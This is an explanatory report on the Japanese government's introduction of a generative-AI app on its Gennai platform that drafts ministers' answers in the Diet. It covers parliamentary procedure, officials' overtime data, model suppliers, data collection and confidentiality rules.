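# Japan's use of AI to draft the government's answers in parliament

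## What the government announced, and how questions are answered in the Diet

The Japanese government is introducing artificial intelligence to help prepare the answers that ministers give to lawmakers in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Career officials do this laborious work, writing answers to the questions a minister expects to face. Under the new system, an AI writes a first draft. Officials then correct it, agree on it with other ministries and give it to the minister, who remains responsible for the answer.

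Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, announced the plan on 3 April 2026 in the Budget Committee of the House of Councillors, the Diet's upper house. He was replying to Masaaki Waki, a lawmaker of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. "The government will take the lead and use AI to tackle human resources shortages," Matsumoto said, according to *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*, a report by the news agency Jiji Press. He added that he wanted to be among the first to use the system. Jiji Press reported that the plan is meant to reduce the burden on officials, and that preparing answers is one of the main causes of extreme overtime in the ministries.

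Staff shortages and overwork are related, but a remedy for one may do little for the other. If an app saves an hour on each answer, officials can go home earlier, or the ministry can manage with fewer officials working the same late hours.

The phrase "take the lead" also had a history. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave the government's AI strategy headquarters seven instructions, which the Digital Agency's *今後のガバメントAI 源内 の展開* (2026) quotes in part. The first was to make thorough use of Gennai and to open it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026. Gennai (GENAI in the agency's English spelling) is the government's own platform for generative AI, which produces text and other material on request. By August 2026 it offered officials more than 40 apps, according to the Digital Agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026).

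Four days after Takaichi's instruction, the cabinet adopted a basic plan for AI, under which the government is to use the technology first to encourage everyone else to do so. The Digital Agency, which builds and runs the system under Matsumoto, also argues in *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) that officials who understand AI from daily use will be better at guiding its introduction into the industries they oversee. The policy is therefore partly a demonstration, and it could succeed as one if many officials use the apps and companies take notice, even if nobody's working day gets shorter.

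### The Diet and its questions

The Diet has two houses. The lower house, the House of Representatives, is stronger and has the last word on the budget and the choice of prime minister. The upper house is the House of Councillors, whose English name recently became the Senate, as Jiji Press noted in August in *Written Questions to Govt Down 90 Pct in Japan Lower House* (2026).

Each house does its detailed work in committees, most of which cover a single field such as judicial affairs. Members of the Budget Committee can ask about almost anything because the budget touches every ministry, and the prime minister and much of the cabinet often attend. In a plenary sitting, where all the members of a house meet together, a lawmaker normally asks a whole set of questions in one speech, and ministers then read out their answers in turn. Committee questioning is harder to prepare for because a lawmaker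 who dislikes the first answer can ask a follow-up question at once. Officials try to have a text ready for that as well.

The Diet sits for only part of the year. An ordinary session opens every January, lasts 150 days unless the Diet extends it, and normally includes the budget debates. The cabinet can call an extraordinary session at other times, usually in the autumn, and must call one if a quarter of the members of either house demand it. When the lower house is dissolved, a special session follows the general election and begins by choosing a prime minister. Because of the February 2026 election, that spring's budget debates took place in a special session, which lasted until July and included the exchange between Waki and Matsumoto.

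Lawmakers can also submit written questions while the Diet is in session. The government is expected to reply in writing within seven days. The cabinet approves each reply, so a written answer states the position of the government as a whole. During the special session of 2026, lawmakers submitted 42 written questions to the lower house and 112 to the upper house, Jiji Press reported. In the ordinary session of 2025, the lower house alone received 352.

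Matsumoto's promise concerns oral questions, which arrive in far greater numbers and leave far less time to answer. The government's personnel bureau counted 1,585 notices of questions between 27 February and 7 April 2026, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026). The cabinet does not approve the minister's reply beforehand, but the reply still binds the government in practice because lawmakers can quote it back years later.

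### From notice to reply

Lawmakers tell the government their questions before a sitting, and officials across the ministries then draft the answers, as Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes. Practice varies a little between ministries, but the work normally runs in this order:

1. Advance notice: the lawmaker sends the government a message about what he or she will ask.
2. Clarification meeting: officials contact the lawmaker's side to find out what the question covers and why the lawmaker is asking it.
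3. Assignment to a division: officials settle which ministry, and which division within it, will write the answer.
4. Search for past answers: the division looks through the Diet's minutes and its own files for what the government has already said.
5. Draft: an official writes the answer, often with further texts for likely follow-up questions.
6. Agreement with other ministries: the division shows the draft to ministries with a stake in the subject and negotiates the wording.
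7. Approval: senior officials in the responsible ministry settle the text.
8. Briefing of the minister: officials take the minister through the answers before the sitting.
9. Delivery: the minister answers in the chamber or committee room and deals with any follow-up.

Officials examine old minutes to avoid contradicting earlier answers, as the Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026) explains. A minister can announce a change of policy, but an accidental change, made because nobody found an exchange from six years before, is harder to defend.

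A draft answer by the Ministry of Justice (2025) shows what this process produces. The ministry's Judicial System Department prepared it for the upper house's judicial affairs committee on 22 May 2025, and the top of the sheet lists the department, the committee, the lawmaker and the office-holders who might answer. The lawmaker, Katsuo Yakura of the Komeito party, wanted to ask about a planned database of civil court judgments. He feared that AI trained on it might produce biased or mistaken accounts of the law, and that these might spread on social media before anyone could respond. He wanted to know what the justice minister intended to do about this.

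In its answer, the department accepted that users would train AI on the database, and concluded that the body running it must first make it accurate and complete. It treated false AI output and the spread of false information online as general problems that government-wide policy would address. It ended by promising to watch how people used the data and take necessary steps, including educating users. The department added in a reference note below the answer that the body could cancel the contract of a user who abused the database, but conceded that this was hardly a quick remedy.

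An AI system could easily imitate most of that answer, since its sentences are cautious and follow a familiar pattern. Deciding how much the ministry should promise would be harder, as would warning the minister that the available remedy is weak. Those choices depend on what the ministry is prepared to do, which past minutes may not reveal. The Digital Agency's division of labour partly reflects this. 日本時事新聞 reports that the app helps with the question, the search and the draft, while officials still handle agreement with other ministries and approval.

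### How a language model drafts an answer

The drafting relies on a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes in reply to instructions. The model first learns to predict which words are likely to come next in a text, and it writes by making such predictions one word or piece of a word at a time. Further training makes it better at following instructions and answering questions.

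This method produces fluent prose, including in the style of a ministry, but does not automatically check it against the record. If an official asks a model what the government told the lower house about some subject in 2019, the model can produce a plausible statement, with a date and a minister's name, that no minister made. Specialists use the term "hallucination" for false or unsupported content that a language model presents as fact. In a Diet answer, it might be an invented statistic or a past commitment that no government gave, and good phrasing would make either harder to notice.

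Retrieval is a common way to reduce the risk. The system first searches a set of documents, then gives the language model what it found and instructs it to write from that material. The Digital Agency demonstrates this with the search app, an older app on Gennai that searches the Diet's minutes. In its example, an official asks whether a baby needs a photograph for a My Number Card, the national identity card. The app adds other wordings, such as "under 1 year old", to the query and searches the minutes. It then ranks the exchanges it finds by relevance and summarises them. The summary in this case is that only infants under one are exempt from the photograph.

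An official can check that conclusion against the exchanges themselves, which is impossible when a model answers from its training alone. But the search may still miss the decisive exchange or return one that a later rule change has made outdated, and the model may misstate a passage that the search found correctly. In the example, the correct answer depends almost entirely on the age limit. A summary that exempted "infants" in general would sound just as plausible but would mislead the parents of a two-year-old.

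The agency does not guarantee that the AI's output is accurate. It tells officials not to adopt a draft as it stands and to compare it with the source documents, 日本時事新聞 reports. This protects the minister from giving a wrong answer only if officials have time to do it.

### From the April promise to the October trial

Some of this technology was already in use when Matsumoto made his announcement. The Digital Agency opened Gennai to its own staff in May 2025, and its tools included an AI app for searching Diet answers. By the end of July, about 950 of the agency's roughly 1,200 employees had used the platform, more than 65,000 times in total, according to the Digital Agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025). Takaichi's instruction that December set the larger target, and on 6 March 2026 the agency announced a pilot for about 180,000 officials across all ministries, according to the list of releases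 in the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI*.

The agency began to develop the app for drafting answers only in April 2026, the month of the exchange in the Budget Committee, with NTT Docomo Business as contractor. Matsumoto's April statement was therefore a promise of the app that opened in October.

The agency launched the wider Gennai pilot in May. On 27 May the Japanese outlet ITmedia reported, according to Digital Today, that Matsumoto had told a plenary sitting of the upper house, "This answer was also drafted by Gennai." He was replying to Mizuho Umemura of the party Sanseito, who had asked how much generative AI was streamlining officials' work. The drafting app did not open to officials until five months later, so the text presumably came from one of Gennai's more general tools. This is a single case, but it complicates any later comparison of answers from before and after the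 app's release, because at least one earlier answer was already drafted with AI.

Development continued through the summer, with officials testing the tool. The agency recruited 102 experienced staff from 16 ministries and agencies to comment on the screens and functions, and 39 younger officials from 15 of them attended a workshop on 14 to 16 July. On 30 October the agency released a trial version on Gennai. An official who enters a lawmaker's question can get several drafts within minutes, according to Jiji Press' *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026).

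About 180,000 officials have access to the Gennai platform, but press coverage has sometimes overstated what that number means. News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* gave it as the number of employees whose workload the app should reduce. Access is a much broader measure, since an official can have it without ever writing a Diet answer.

The trial runs during an extraordinary session that opened on 5 October and is due to end on 12 December, after 69 days. Officials will have had about six weeks to use the app on real parliamentary business. The trial is still under way in early December 2026. The agency plans to revise the app based on officials' comments and begin full service with the ordinary session in January 2027, when the next budget comes before the Diet.

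## Why preparing answers keeps officials at work past midnight

How much the drafting app can help officials depends on what keeps them at work late at night. The most detailed evidence comes from the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs (内閣人事局), which manages personnel policy for the national civil service and regularly surveys the ministries' Diet work. It published its latest results on 14 September 2026. On average, officials could not start on the last answer until 18:28 the evening before a committee met, and they finished all the answers at 01:27, nearly seven hours later, 日本時事新聞 reports.

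内閣人事局's *令和７年国会対応業務に関する調査 結果* (2025) sets out the survey method, which has changed little from year to year. All 26 ministries and agencies in Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's government district, report on questions in the Budget Committees and in the committees covering their own fields. The survey excludes plenary sittings. For each lawmaker's turn, the ministries record when the committee fixed its meeting, when notice of the questions arrived, how officials clarified them and how many answers they wrote. For each committee day, they also record when work on the last answer could begin and when every answer was ready. The bureau ran the last three surveys while the Budget Committees were meeting, so the results cover some of the heaviest weeks of the year.

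| Session | Weeks surveyed | Last answer could begin | All answers ready | Interval | Notices after 18:00 the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 14 Nov–10 Dec | 19:54 | 02:56 | 7 h 02 min | 56 of 864 (6.5%) |
| Spring 2023 | 15 May–21 June | 18:26 | 01:42 | 7 h 16 min | 39 of 1,227 (3.2%) |
| Autumn 2023 | 13 Nov–13 Dec | 18:26 | 01:31 | 7 h 05 min | 26 of 1,022 (2.5%) |
| Spring 2024 | 5 Feb–31 Mar | 18:18 | 00:48 | 6 h 30 min | 173 of 2,500 (6.9%) |
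| Spring 2025 | 4 Feb–31 Mar | 18:32 | 01:48 | 7 h 16 min | 96 of 2,358 (4.1%) |
| Spring 2026 | 27 Feb–7 Apr | 18:28 | 01:27 | 6 h 59 min | 101 of 1,585 (6.4%) |

The only large change came between the first two surveys, when work on the last answer began 88 minutes earlier and ended 74 minutes earlier. Some of that improvement was probably real. In the upper house's Budget Committee alone, the starting time moved from 19:13 in autumn 2022 to 18:24 the following March, according to 内閣人事局's *参・予算委員会における最終答弁作成着手可能時刻* (2023). But autumn 2022 may have been an unusually bad session. 内閣人事局's *国会対応業務に関する実態調査 結果* (2023) gives 18:46 as a reference figure for autumn 2020. Since 2023 the starting time has stayed close to that, varying by only 14 minutes, while the finishing time has varied by an hour with no trend.

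Late notices do not explain that variation in finishing times. In spring 2024 the share of notices arriving after 18:00 was the highest of the six surveys, as 内閣人事局's *国会対応業務に関するデータ集計 結果* (2024) shows, yet officials finished earlier than in any other. The share was lowest in autumn 2023, according to 内閣人事局's January edition of *国会対応業務に関するデータ集計 結果* (2024), and officials were still at work at 1:30 a.m. The six surveys differ in length and time of year, so they cannot establish what keeps officials working late, but they suggest that a small fall in late notices would not be enough to get officials home before midnight.

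Most notices arrive in good time. In 2025 half of them came at least two days before the sitting, and the average arrival time was 11:30 on the previous working day. (The bureau counts anything earlier than 09:30 that day as 09:30.) But officials could not begin the last answer until 18:32, because a single late question sets the time for the whole committee day. Even after a notice arrives, officials can write little until they have clarified the question and decided which division will answer it.

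### What happens during the seven hours

The surveys measure elapsed time, so the interval of nearly seven hours includes more than writing. It starts when the last question is ready for a division to answer and ends when the last text is complete. Officials who received their questions at noon may have worked all afternoon before it starts. During the interval, many officials are waiting for another ministry to accept a sentence or for a superior to approve a draft. 日本時事新聞 describes the nearly seven hours as the time taken to find material, write a draft and check it for consistency, which makes the app's possible contribution look larger than it is.

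The headline figure also leaves out some of the longest jobs, because it includes only work that fell between 09:30 on the working day before the sitting and 09:30 the next morning. When the bureau recalculated the autumn 2022 figure to include weekends and public holidays, the average interval rose to nine hours and 58 minutes.

How much officials have to write depends little on how long a lawmaker will speak. In the same survey, 内閣人事局 compared each lawmaker's allotted time with the number of answers a ministry prepared, including answers to questions that officials merely expected. Time accounted for about 5 percent of the variation (R² = 0.0532). The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because the bureau did not add together the answers that different ministries wrote for the same lawmaker. But a lawmaker with ten minutes can still create a lot of work by sending a long or vague list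 of questions.

The best account of how long officials wait for notice of questions is 内閣人事局's *国会に関する業務の調査（調査結果）* (2016), a survey of 17 ministries about the evenings before committee sittings in April and May 2016. The last notice arrived at 20:41 on average, and ministries took until 22:40 on average to settle which office would answer each question. In ten of the 17, every bureau normally stayed on standby when the working day ended at 18:15 if any notice was still missing.

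Many of the officials on standby had no answers to work on. In the divisions surveyed in April, 452 people were waiting at 18:15, and 201 of them (about 44 percent) ended up working on answers. In May the proportion was 37.3 percent. In divisions that kept their entire staff behind, fewer than one in five worked on an answer, compared with about 63 percent in divisions that kept only the people likely to write one.

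Drafting was less than half of the labour for each answer. On average, an answer needed 1.01 people to write it, 0.89 to help with tasks such as preparing reference material, and 0.87 to copy and carry papers.

These proportions have probably improved. By the end of 2018, all 17 ministries were limiting standby to the offices likely to be needed, and 16 were posting the status of the next day's questions on their internal networks, according to the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs' *国会に関する業務の調査・第３回目（調査結果）* (2018). But the underlying problem is hard to remove. In the Cabinet Secretariat's collection of officials' suggestions, *職員からの提案意見（国会関係業務）*, one official points out that contact staff in every ministry have to stay when a single lawmaker has not sent questions for the Budget Committee.

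### Overtime and the shortage of staff

The National Personnel Authority (人事院), which oversees officials' pay and conditions, counted 5,121 central government employees who worked more than 100 hours of overtime in a month during fiscal 2024, the year to March 2025. That is roughly five extra hours every working day. It also counted 7,118 who averaged more than 80 hours a month over a period of two to six months. Jiji Press notes that both levels are recognised thresholds for the risk of death from overwork. Some people presumably appear in both counts, so the two cannot be added.

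Besides Diet answers, the main causes of excess overtime are work on the budget and legislation. The totals do not show how much overtime each causes, and the same official may well draft a bill by day and prepare answers about it at night. Even a perfect drafting app would therefore remove only part of the excess. In its August 2026 recommendations, 人事院 (2026) promised to extend its hands-on support to more ministries to minimise overtime beyond the legal limits, such as 100 hours a month.

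The government connects these hours with its difficulty finding staff. The working-age population is shrinking, private firms are recruiting harder, and the civil service is starting to lose the competition, according to 内閣人事局's *令和８年度における人事管理運営方針* (2026), the personnel policy the prime minister approved in March. The policy warns that ministries will keep losing the people they recruit unless younger officials find the work rewarding. A summary, 内閣官房's *令和８年度「人事管理運営方針」について* (2026), lists generative AI among the ways to cut overtime.

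The warning is plausible but weaker evidence than the overtime counts. It does not distinguish officials who leave because of late nights from those who leave for better pay or more interesting work, so it cannot show how much reducing late-night work would ease the shortage.

### Earlier questions and earlier committee dates

The most obvious remedy is for lawmakers to send their questions sooner. In 1999 the main parties agreed that questioners should, in principle, give notice by noon two days before a sitting. In 2014 they replaced that deadline with a promise to try to give notice "promptly", and the lower house's steering committee directors repeated the promise in 2023 and 2025.

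The Constitutional Democratic Party (立憲民主党), an opposition party, reproduced these agreements in *「衆議院における『質問通告』の期限について」メモ* (2025) to show that the noon deadline no longer exists. According to the memo, the parties dropped it because committees often schedule meetings only the day before. The party adds that its members send Budget Committee questions by noon the day before, and that the government has never complained.

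The party was defending its own conduct, but the bureau's counts largely support its point about scheduling. In spring 2025, 55 of the 96 notices that arrived after 18:00 were for committees that had fixed their meeting only the day before. In spring 2024, 100 of the 173 late notices were for such last-minute meetings. In the surveys, about 14 percent of notices for last-minute meetings came after 18:00, compared with about 2 percent for meetings scheduled earlier.

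The timetable does not always explain why lawmakers give late notice of their questions. In spring 2023, only four of the 39 late notices concerned a committee meeting called the day before, according to 内閣人事局's *国会対応業務に関するデータ集計 結果* (2023). The lawmakers who gave the other 35 had known the date for longer.

Under the 2023 agreement, when a lawmaker gives notice of a question extremely late, their parliamentary group is to look into the reasons and try to take whatever steps are necessary. Officials have proposed much firmer rules. Suggestions in the Cabinet Secretariat's collection include setting a deadline at the close of business the day before and publishing the names of lawmakers who miss it. Another would treat a late question as never asked, or let the ministry answer it later in writing.

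A strict deadline for submitting questions would weaken the Diet's scrutiny of the government. Parties bargain over when committees meet, and if late questions did not count, a party could limit the questioning by delaying agreement on a date. Lawmakers would find it harder to ask about that morning's news, and ministers would have longer to prepare for awkward subjects. A deadline would be easier to defend if committees had to fix their dates several days ahead. The parties in the Diet would have to make both changes, which the ministries can only request.

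### Online meetings and quicker approval

The 2023 agreement also encouraged lawmakers to hold clarification meetings online, which would spare officials the trip to the Diet. But the share of notices followed by an online meeting fell from 10.4 percent in spring 2023, just before the agreement, to 5.2 percent in spring 2025, while the share followed by a meeting in person rose from 45.4 to 60.3 percent.

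More online meetings would do little for the questions that arrive latest. Of the 96 notices that arrived after 18:00 in 2025, officials handled 80 without a meeting, for example by telephone, 15 in person and one online. Online meetings would help more earlier in the day, when officials still visit lawmakers' offices for most questions. A ministry cannot make that change alone, because the lawmaker must agree to meet online.

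Ministries have more control over the work after the meeting, and several have reorganised it with ordinary office software. According to the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs (内閣人事局), by early 2023 the Foreign Ministry was posting questions on an internal system that alerted the division responsible and that officials could read on their phones. The education ministry had set up a closed chat channel for Diet answers. When a bill was likely to bring many questions, it assigned separate teams to clarify the questions, draft answers, correct them and negotiate with other ministries.

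The economy ministry set time limits under which its central secretariat was to clear an answer within 90 minutes of the list of questions going out, the minister's secretary was to clear it within three hours, and the division was to submit the final text within four. The ministry was still working to enforce these limits, and the bureau reports no results. The four-hour target is shorter than the government-wide interval of about seven hours, which implies that a ministry can demand faster decisions without changing how answers are written.

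Under the Digital Agency's reforms, its ministers also began to answer from tablets, and early-morning briefings could take place online. One staff member told the bureau that this had greatly reduced the burden of printing answers and attaching index tabs late at night.

Such habits had not spread far. In November and December 2022, the government asked 3,495 officials with experience of Diet work which improvements they thought were in place. The most common reply, from 27.3 percent, was that fewer copies were printed. About a fifth thought that answers needed fewer approvals than before, and 16.7 percent that ministers' briefings had moved online. The bureau has since collected and shared examples from the ministries, but the finishing times in its later surveys barely changed.

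### Fewer appearances by ministers

Another proposal is to call the prime minister to the Diet less often. On 14 October 2026 Fumitake Fujita of the Japan Innovation Party told the lower house's Budget Committee that the prime minister had attended the Diet on 72 days in 2022. The British prime minister had attended parliament on 50 days and the German chancellor on 13, according to 日本時事新聞's *国会改革の小委、首相の国会出席は議題に並ばず 5回128分のうち114分は会議録に発言載らず* (2026). Fujita suggested that the prime minister answer questions on the largest national issues and leave the rest to the responsible ministers.

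His figures came from Next Japan Initiative, a private think tank that would go further. It wants prime ministers to generally stay away from committees, including the Budget Committee, and answer mainly in debates between party leaders.

The constitution leaves room to reduce the time ministers spend in the Diet. Article 63 obliges the prime minister and other ministers to attend when a house asks for them, but each house decides when to ask. Politics is the larger obstacle. Keiichi Koshimizu, speaking for the opposition on 5 October, said it firmly opposed reducing the time that the prime minister or other ministers spend in committee. Takaichi replied to Fujita that the matter was for the Diet to decide and that she would continue to attend when asked. A Liberal Democratic Party team is discussing the idea but has not yet published a limit on days. The lower house's subcommittee on Diet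 reform has left the idea off its agenda.

It is also unclear how much more sleep officials would get. The proposals mainly concern the prime minister's time. If a question goes to the health minister instead, an official in the health ministry still has to write the answer, although it may no longer need approval from the prime minister's staff. Officials would save time mainly if there were fewer questions, or fewer days on which a committee can call on every ministry at once. But the government would then face less questioning, which is what the opposition objects to.

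### What software could shorten

The drafting app will have almost no effect on the hours before officials can start drafting the last answer. It cannot make a committee set its date or a lawmaker send a notice, as 日本時事新聞 points out. It can suggest what officials should ask in the clarification meeting, which might save a second telephone call. Software can also send a question to the right division within seconds, but ministries did not need generative AI for that. When two ministries each think the other should answer, their managers still have to decide which one will.

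After that point the possible savings are larger. A language model with retrieval can speed up searching old minutes, assembling reference material, producing a first text and comparing it with earlier answers. The 2016 figures suggest that this could help the officials who assist with answers almost as much as those who write them, but officials would have to spend some of the time saved checking the model's work. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) reports the Digital Agency's estimate that Gennai users save about 1.83 hours a week, but the estimate comes from a survey taken before the drafting app opened.

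The time it takes ministries to agree and senior officials to approve answers may well determine when work finishes, and the app leaves both steps to people. A ministry might have forty routine answers to prepare and one that commits it to spending money. If the app saves half an hour on each of the forty, the officials drafting them can go home earlier. But if the finance ministry and the division responsible argue over the remaining answer until one in the morning, the bureau's next survey will still record that as the finishing time.

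## The platform: models, data and what may be typed in

The drafting app runs on Gennai, so its usefulness depends partly on decisions the Digital Agency made for the whole platform. Officials preparing answers can use only the models and documents that Gennai offers, and may type in only what the security rules permit.

The Digital Agency built Gennai because officials could not put sensitive material into outside AI services. It described the software's several layers in a presentation in September 2026.

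| Layer | What it contains | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Web interface | The pages where officials choose an app, enter text and read the result | The agency, which adapted a program from Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Apps | General tools such as chat and translation, and tools for government work such as legal research | Mostly the agency's own staff; NTT Docomo Business for the drafting app |
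| Language models | The systems that write the text | Anthropic and Amazon, with Japanese companies on trial |
| Data | Laws, white papers and the official gazette, plus ministries' own manuals | The ministries, the National Printing Bureau and the contractor TOPPAN |
| Government Cloud | The computers that store the data and run the models | Approved private cloud companies |

The app handles retrieval, passes the official's request to a language model and shows the reply on the web page. The agency kept the layers loosely connected so that it could replace one without rebuilding the others. But a new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the agency has to retest its apps whenever it changes models.

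The Government Cloud consists of private cloud services that meet the state's technical requirements, with added controls. Ministries can use these services without a separate tender. In November 2025 the suppliers were four American companies, AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to a presentation by the Digital Agency's chief cloud officer. Japan's Sakura Internet was preparing to join in April 2026.

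On 24 April 2026 the Digital Agency also published the source code for part of Gennai, for companies and local governments to use and adapt (*Release of Government AI "GENAI" as Open Source Software (OSS)*, 2026). A ministry can use the code to run its own copy, but must then take responsibility for it. The agency does not promise to maintain the public code permanently.

### From one agency to 39 bodies

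Apolitical reports that the agency opened Gennai to a few hundred people in selected ministries in January 2026, eight months after its own staff of about 1,200 began using it. The agriculture and environment ministries and the National Police Agency joined on a larger scale by March, and the finance and foreign ministries joined in May. About 100,000 people had access on 29 May. The remaining 80,000, including staff of the defence, education, health and economy ministries, were due to get access from June.

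The full pilot covers 39 bodies and has 180,000 users. That is a little under a third of Japan's roughly 590,000 national public employees (including the armed forces). The users include all staff at ministry headquarters and some in regional offices. Staff of the Supreme Court and the lower house's secretariat also use the tool, so an agency under a cabinet minister runs a system for staff of a chamber that questions the cabinet.

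### The models officials can choose

In March 2026 officials using Gennai's chat app could choose between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from the American company Anthropic, and Amazon's Nova Lite. Lists that the Digital Agency drew up in February and May also included the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. By August the agency had dropped that model and added Claude Opus 4.8, according to a later agency presentation. Offering several models lets officials use a cheaper one for simple work and a stronger one for a difficult text, but they have to judge which model each task needs.

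The suppliers have changed more than these lists suggest. The Digital Agency's usage figures for the summer of 2025 (デジタル庁, 2025) include Gemini Playground, an app that combined AI with web search. By February 2026 the app was no longer on the agency's list. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) described Gennai as powered by its technology. The Japan Times reported that the agency intended to offer jointly developed services to other ministries once those services were secure enough, and that OpenAI planned to seek certification under ISMAP, the government's security scheme for cloud services. But the agency's 2026 lists of chat models include nothing from OpenAI.

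The agency does not appear to have disclosed which model the drafting app uses. Its August presentation identified the contractor and the app's functions, but not the model. The omission matters more to outsiders than to officials, who can check a draft against its sources without knowing which model wrote it. A lawmaker cannot tell whether a foreign company's model drafted the minister's answer, and researchers cannot tell whether officials will use the same model in January that they tried in October.

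### The case for Japanese models

In a digital policy plan of July 2026, the cabinet adopted a principle it calls "AI sovereignty" so that the government's work does not depend on one foreign supplier. The cabinet wants Japan to be able to make its own choices about AI, replace any supplier and keep working if someone cuts off access. The principle covers data, computing power, models and day-to-day operation.

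Keeping data in Japan achieves only part of this. A foreign model can run in a Japanese data centre, but its owner can raise the price, retire the model or withdraw from the market, and the owner's government can restrict what the owner can sell. Under the July plan, the agency will compare models during fiscal 2026 and then develop a system that can choose between them by task and cost. The system should also be able to switch models when a supplier fails or withdraws.

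The agency invited Japanese developers to apply in December 2025, selected five the following March and signed contracts with them in May:

- NTT Data, for tsuzumi 2
- SoftBank, for Sarashina3 mini
- NEC, for cotomi v3
- Fujitsu, for Takane 32B
- Preferred Networks, for PLaMo 2.0 Prime

Some ministries are to try the models and assess how well they suit government work. On 10 July the Digital Agency announced the start of a trial on a Japanese cloud, according to its list of releases. Three of the models were to run on Sakura Internet's service, where the agency would compare their responses with those of Claude and Nova, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). The agency scheduled another call for Japanese models for November 2026 and plans to run its own tests before selecting any. It plans to start paying for the chosen models in fiscal 2027.

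Gennai already uses a Japanese model for one narrower task, translating between Japanese and English. The tool, from Preferred Networks, has been available to officials since December 2025 and runs entirely inside the Government Cloud.

Language and political context are further reasons to want a Japanese model. The July plan commits the agency to looking for bias towards particular values as well as differences in ability. A model trained mainly on foreign text might use another country's name for a disputed island in a Diet answer, and an official would have to notice and correct it.

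The policy is also meant to support Japan's AI industry. The government wants its purchases to create demand for Japanese models and its officials' comments to help the companies improve them. This aim conflicts with the agency's principle of choosing models on performance, regardless of origin, if the Japanese models do worse in the tests. The government must then either accept weaker drafts, which take officials longer to correct, or remain dependent on foreign companies for its most demanding work.

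If officials can still write Diet answers themselves, losing a supplier would be inconvenient but not disastrous. In its August presentation, the agency said officials should remain able to do important work when AI is unavailable. That will be harder to ensure as more of them learn the job with the app.

### Eighteen million pages

A language model's training material comes largely from websites, books and news, and it may be out of date or contain little about Japanese administration. The agency is therefore assembling government documents that Gennai can search when an official asks a question. It estimates that the collection will exceed 18 million pages, in 360,000 files with about 15.5 billion characters.

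The gazette, in which the government publishes new laws and official notices, is a large part of this work. The agency is buying issues from 3 May 1947, the day the present constitution took effect, to the end of February 2027. TOPPAN is collecting other material. It has to clear the rights, turn scanned pages into text, clean that up and label each document so software can find it.

This work can introduce errors, such as a misread digit in an old table, and because the collection is old, searches are more likely to return outdated results. The agency also has to keep updating and deleting documents. It left the collection out of its open-source release partly because of this upkeep and partly because of copyright.

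The collection may help the drafting app less than its size suggests. The agency says the app works from past Diet minutes and reference documents that officials supply, so it is unclear how much of the wider collection the app will search. The contracts for gathering the data also run until March 2027, two months after the app's planned full launch. Ministries' own files, such as manuals and commentaries on individual laws, may be more useful for many answers, but each ministry has to prepare them.

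### What an official may type in

Japanese ministries sort information into three grades of confidentiality. Level 1 is material they could release to the public. Level 2 is material they could probably withhold under the freedom of information law, such as an unfinished policy discussion. Level 3 is material they must handle as secret documents.

Officials may enter material up to level 2 into Gennai, but each ministry decides what its own staff may enter and on what conditions. A limit of level 1 would have made the drafting app nearly useless, since an answer under preparation is often level 2. Leaving the details to ministries allows rules to suit work as different as tax inspection and tourism. But it could complicate joint answers, because one ministry might enter a passage that another would not.

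The agency's contracts forbid suppliers from using officials' inputs, or the replies, to train or improve their models. Otherwise, a sentence from a draft answer might later influence the model's replies to other users. The models run in the Government Cloud in Japan, where the agency also stores the data. The agency can therefore offer only models that suppliers will run in Japan on these terms.

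Despite these protections, other government staff may see what an official types and what the AI produces. In draft rules of April 2025, デジタル庁 (2025) told officials to accept in advance that they might have to give their inputs and outputs to the government staff responsible for an AI system. Those staff may need the text to investigate a fault, but a ministry's draft could reach people outside the ministry as a result. The government adopted the accompanying guideline in May 2025, and the Digital Agency's revised version of 12 June 2026 is binding on ministries.

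The effect on Diet answers depends on the question. Suppose a lawmaker asks how many families receive a childcare subsidy. If the ministry has published the figure, it is level 1 and an official can enter it freely. But if the official wants to add that the minister will use the figure to justify ending the subsidy, that addition is probably level 2, even though the figure is public.

Gennai's general limit would allow the official to enter the unannounced decision, unless the ministry has a stricter rule. Leaving it out is also risky, because a model working only from past minutes might draft an assurance that the subsidy will continue, and the minister might repeat a promise the ministry is about to break. The official could instead tell the model to avoid any commitment about next year, which would reveal less but still hint at the plan.

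A diplomatic question can involve information at all three levels. The date of an announced summit is level 1, and an official's notes on what the other government may ask for are probably level 2. A negotiating position in a secret document is level 3 and must stay out of Gennai. The app could still collect ministers' public statements, but officials would have to write the sensitive part elsewhere, so it would save less time on answers that need particular care.

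About 90 percent of government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, and none had reported a risk incident, according to a Digital Agency survey summarised in MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027*. This is mildly reassuring, but the survey predates the large pilot and would miss any leaks the agencies hadn't noticed.

### The Gennai Standards

On 20 October 2026, ten days before the drafting app opened, the agency published the Gennai Standards, a set of rules on governance, security and safety. Japan's AI Safety Institute helped prepare them, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*. The standards set separate duties for the officials who use Gennai, the managers who oversee it in each ministry and the agency staff who develop it.

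The first principle for users is to use AI actively rather than avoid it unduly. Most of the others limit how they use it, including a rule against copying unchecked output into official documents. Officials must also use only AI services that their organisation has approved, so they may not paste a draft answer into a chatbot on their phone, where the agency's contracts would not apply. This rule will be harder to enforce if outside services become noticeably better than Gennai's.

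Officials may use AI to search for information about a person only when their duties require it. They must not use it to infer beliefs the person has not expressed, predict the person's future behaviour, or build files on individuals from several sources.

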